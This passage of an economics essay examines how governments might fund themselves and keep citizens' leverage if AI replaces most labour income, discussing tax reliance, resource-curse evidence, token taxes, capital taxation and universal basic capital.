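| Labour taxes | 46 | 5 | 5 |
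| Consumption taxes | 31 | 31 | 31 |
| Taxes on other companies | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Other taxes | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Taxes on AI companies | 0 | 41 | 160 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 219 |
| Tax reliance | 100% | 59% | 27% |

The 160 depends on how much people earn now. Taxes average about 34 per cent of GDP in these countries, so labour taxes are about 15.5 per cent of GDP. If labour costs are 60 per cent of GDP, the American share that Kulveit and colleagues cite, workers take home about 44.5 per cent of GDP. Replacing nine-tenths of that would cost 40 per cent of GDP, or 119 on the table's scale. Adding the 41 in lost taxes gives 160.

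Replacing the taxes alone would leave the country rather like Norway. Replacing people's pay as well would bring its tax reliance close to Nigeria's 22 per cent. Economic growth would make the payments easier to afford but would not change the country's reliance on tax. If AI tripled GDP, the 160 would fall from 54 to 18 per cent of GDP but would still be 73 per cent of revenue.

No such shift has begun. The OECD (2025) reports that tax revenue in OECD countries reached a record 34.1 per cent of GDP in 2024, and that labour taxes drove the increase. Drago and Laine suggest watching for budgets that look more like those of Norway, Saudi Arabia or the Democratic Republic of Congo than like the OECD average. But this sign can mislead. When energy prices peaked in 2022, company taxes supplied 42 per cent of Norway's tax revenue and personal income tax only 19 per cent, according to the OECD's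 *Revenue Statistics 2024* (2024), yet Norwegian voters could still remove their government.

### Taxing people's benefits

Even the 27 per cent in the table is too high as a measure of citizens' leverage, because much of the consumption tax would come from money the state had just paid out. If the state gives someone 100 and takes 20 back in VAT, it could get the same result by paying 80 and charging no VAT. A person who avoided the tax by buying off the books would gain little, because the state could cut their next payment.

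Suppose two-thirds of people's spending came from state payments. Then 21 of the 31 in consumption taxes would be the state's own money coming back. Excluding that 21, revenue would be 198 and tax reliance would be 19 per cent. The other 10 would be paid out of wages, savings and profits, and only that part of the consumption taxes would show that the state still relied on income it did not already control.

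Governments already tax some of the money they pay out. Tax on pensions and social benefits made up 29.6 per cent of Italy's personal income tax revenue in 2023, although that includes tax on occupational pensions. If Collier is right that visible taxes provoke scrutiny, taxing benefits may lead people to watch how the government spends money, but it would give them little bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues expect the government to have the leverage instead, since a government that pays most people's income can threaten to stop. Kuwait's government has shown how such a threat might work by revoking people's citizenship.

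### Is the resource curse a sound starting point?

Drago and Laine treat the resource curse as better established than it is. Scholars still dispute whether a political curse exists, and recent work suggests that it depends on local conditions. *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse* (Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu, 2026) studies Brazilian municipalities that receive offshore oil royalties under rules that allocate them almost at random. The money helped incumbents win re-election where institutions were weak. Swenson and Schmoll do not blame oil for the weakness of democracy in Guyana.

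If rents do harm mainly where institutions are already weak, a strong democracy might cope with AI income. But in the strong democracies that coped with oil, people ran the institutions and citizens who mostly worked watched over them, so that record is only partly reassuring.

People who neither work nor pay tax might also protect themselves by voting. Pensioners are the closest current example. Most do little paid work and many receive more from the state than they pay, yet politicians in rich democracies are usually reluctant to cut their pensions. This is a good objection to the claim that governments neglect anyone who brings in no revenue, but it is less reassuring about a whole society of such people, because pensioners live in states that still need workers, soldiers and officials. Voting also protects people only if someone counts the votes honestly and makes the loser leave office,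 as Guyana's disputed 2020 election showed.

### Replacing the revenue, or the leverage too?

Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text by which companies measure and bill for AI use. At a rate of 10 per cent, a company that billed a customer $1 would owe 10 cents to the country where the customer lives, so Greece or Argentina could raise money from models that run elsewhere. Cloud computing companies would check the token counts. If they could not verify a count, the government would charge a standard amount for that type of model, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the model's inner workings.

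Irwin and colleagues discuss practical problems with the proposal. Companies could run open models on their own machines, out of the auditors' sight. The United States might retaliate, as it threatened to do over European taxes on digital services. The tax could also discourage innovation, so they suggest exempting small firms and phasing it in only when AI profits become very large.

Another difficulty is that the tax would apply only to final consumers. A bank that replaced a thousand clerks with AI would pay nothing on the tokens it used, so the tax would do little to remove the incentive to replace workers. The tax would raise revenue and spread it among more countries, but citizens would gain hardly any leverage, particularly if they bought their AI services with state benefits.

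Korinek and Lockwood set out a broader plan for public finance as wages decline. They calculate the most that labour taxes could raise as a share of output:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)).

Here α is capital's share of output, and ε measures how much people reduce their work when taxes take more of their pay. If ε is 0.5, the ceiling is 46 per cent of output when labour's share is 60 per cent, 9.5 per cent when labour's share is 10 per cent, and 1 per cent when labour's share is 1 per cent.

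Korinek and Lockwood would first shift taxation to consumption. Consumption taxes would later raise too little if AI systems used most of their output to expand, because people would never buy that output. The government would then tax AI capital directly, deciding each year how much to take and how much to leave to grow. In their simplest model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 per cent a year. If growth is fast and people are less willing to postpone consumption, it is about 11 per cent.

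They make clear that this is a plan for raising revenue. Their model assumes a government that wants to maximise its people's welfare and can tax an AI sector that owns all the capital. Drago and Laine worry that a government that didn't need its citizens would stop wanting to maximise their welfare, and no tax rate can resolve that worry.

Public ownership funds, which Korinek and Lockwood also discuss, would give the state a share of AI profits without discouraging investment. They work best if governments buy their stakes early, while wages still supply most tax revenue. Politically, a fund could resemble Norway's or Kuwait's. It would make the government less dependent on taxpayers, and citizens would control the money only to the extent that their parliament did. Windfall clauses, under which AI companies promise to share exceptional profits, would leave people relying on the companies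 to keep that promise.

Giving individuals shares in AI companies, a proposal called universal basic capital, would do more for citizens' leverage over the government. People would have an income that did not pass through the budget, and the government would have to tax them to get any of it. That would recreate part of a taxed economy. Shareholders would still have less leverage than workers, because they cannot go on strike and a government could freeze or seize shares far more easily than it could make people work well.

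Drago and Laine would rather keep people economically useful by developing AI that makes workers more productive and that ordinary users control. If this worked, it would preserve wages and the bargaining power that comes with them. But Korinek and Lockwood warn that steering technology this way stops being effective once labour has lost most of its value, so governments would have to start while they still depend on workers.
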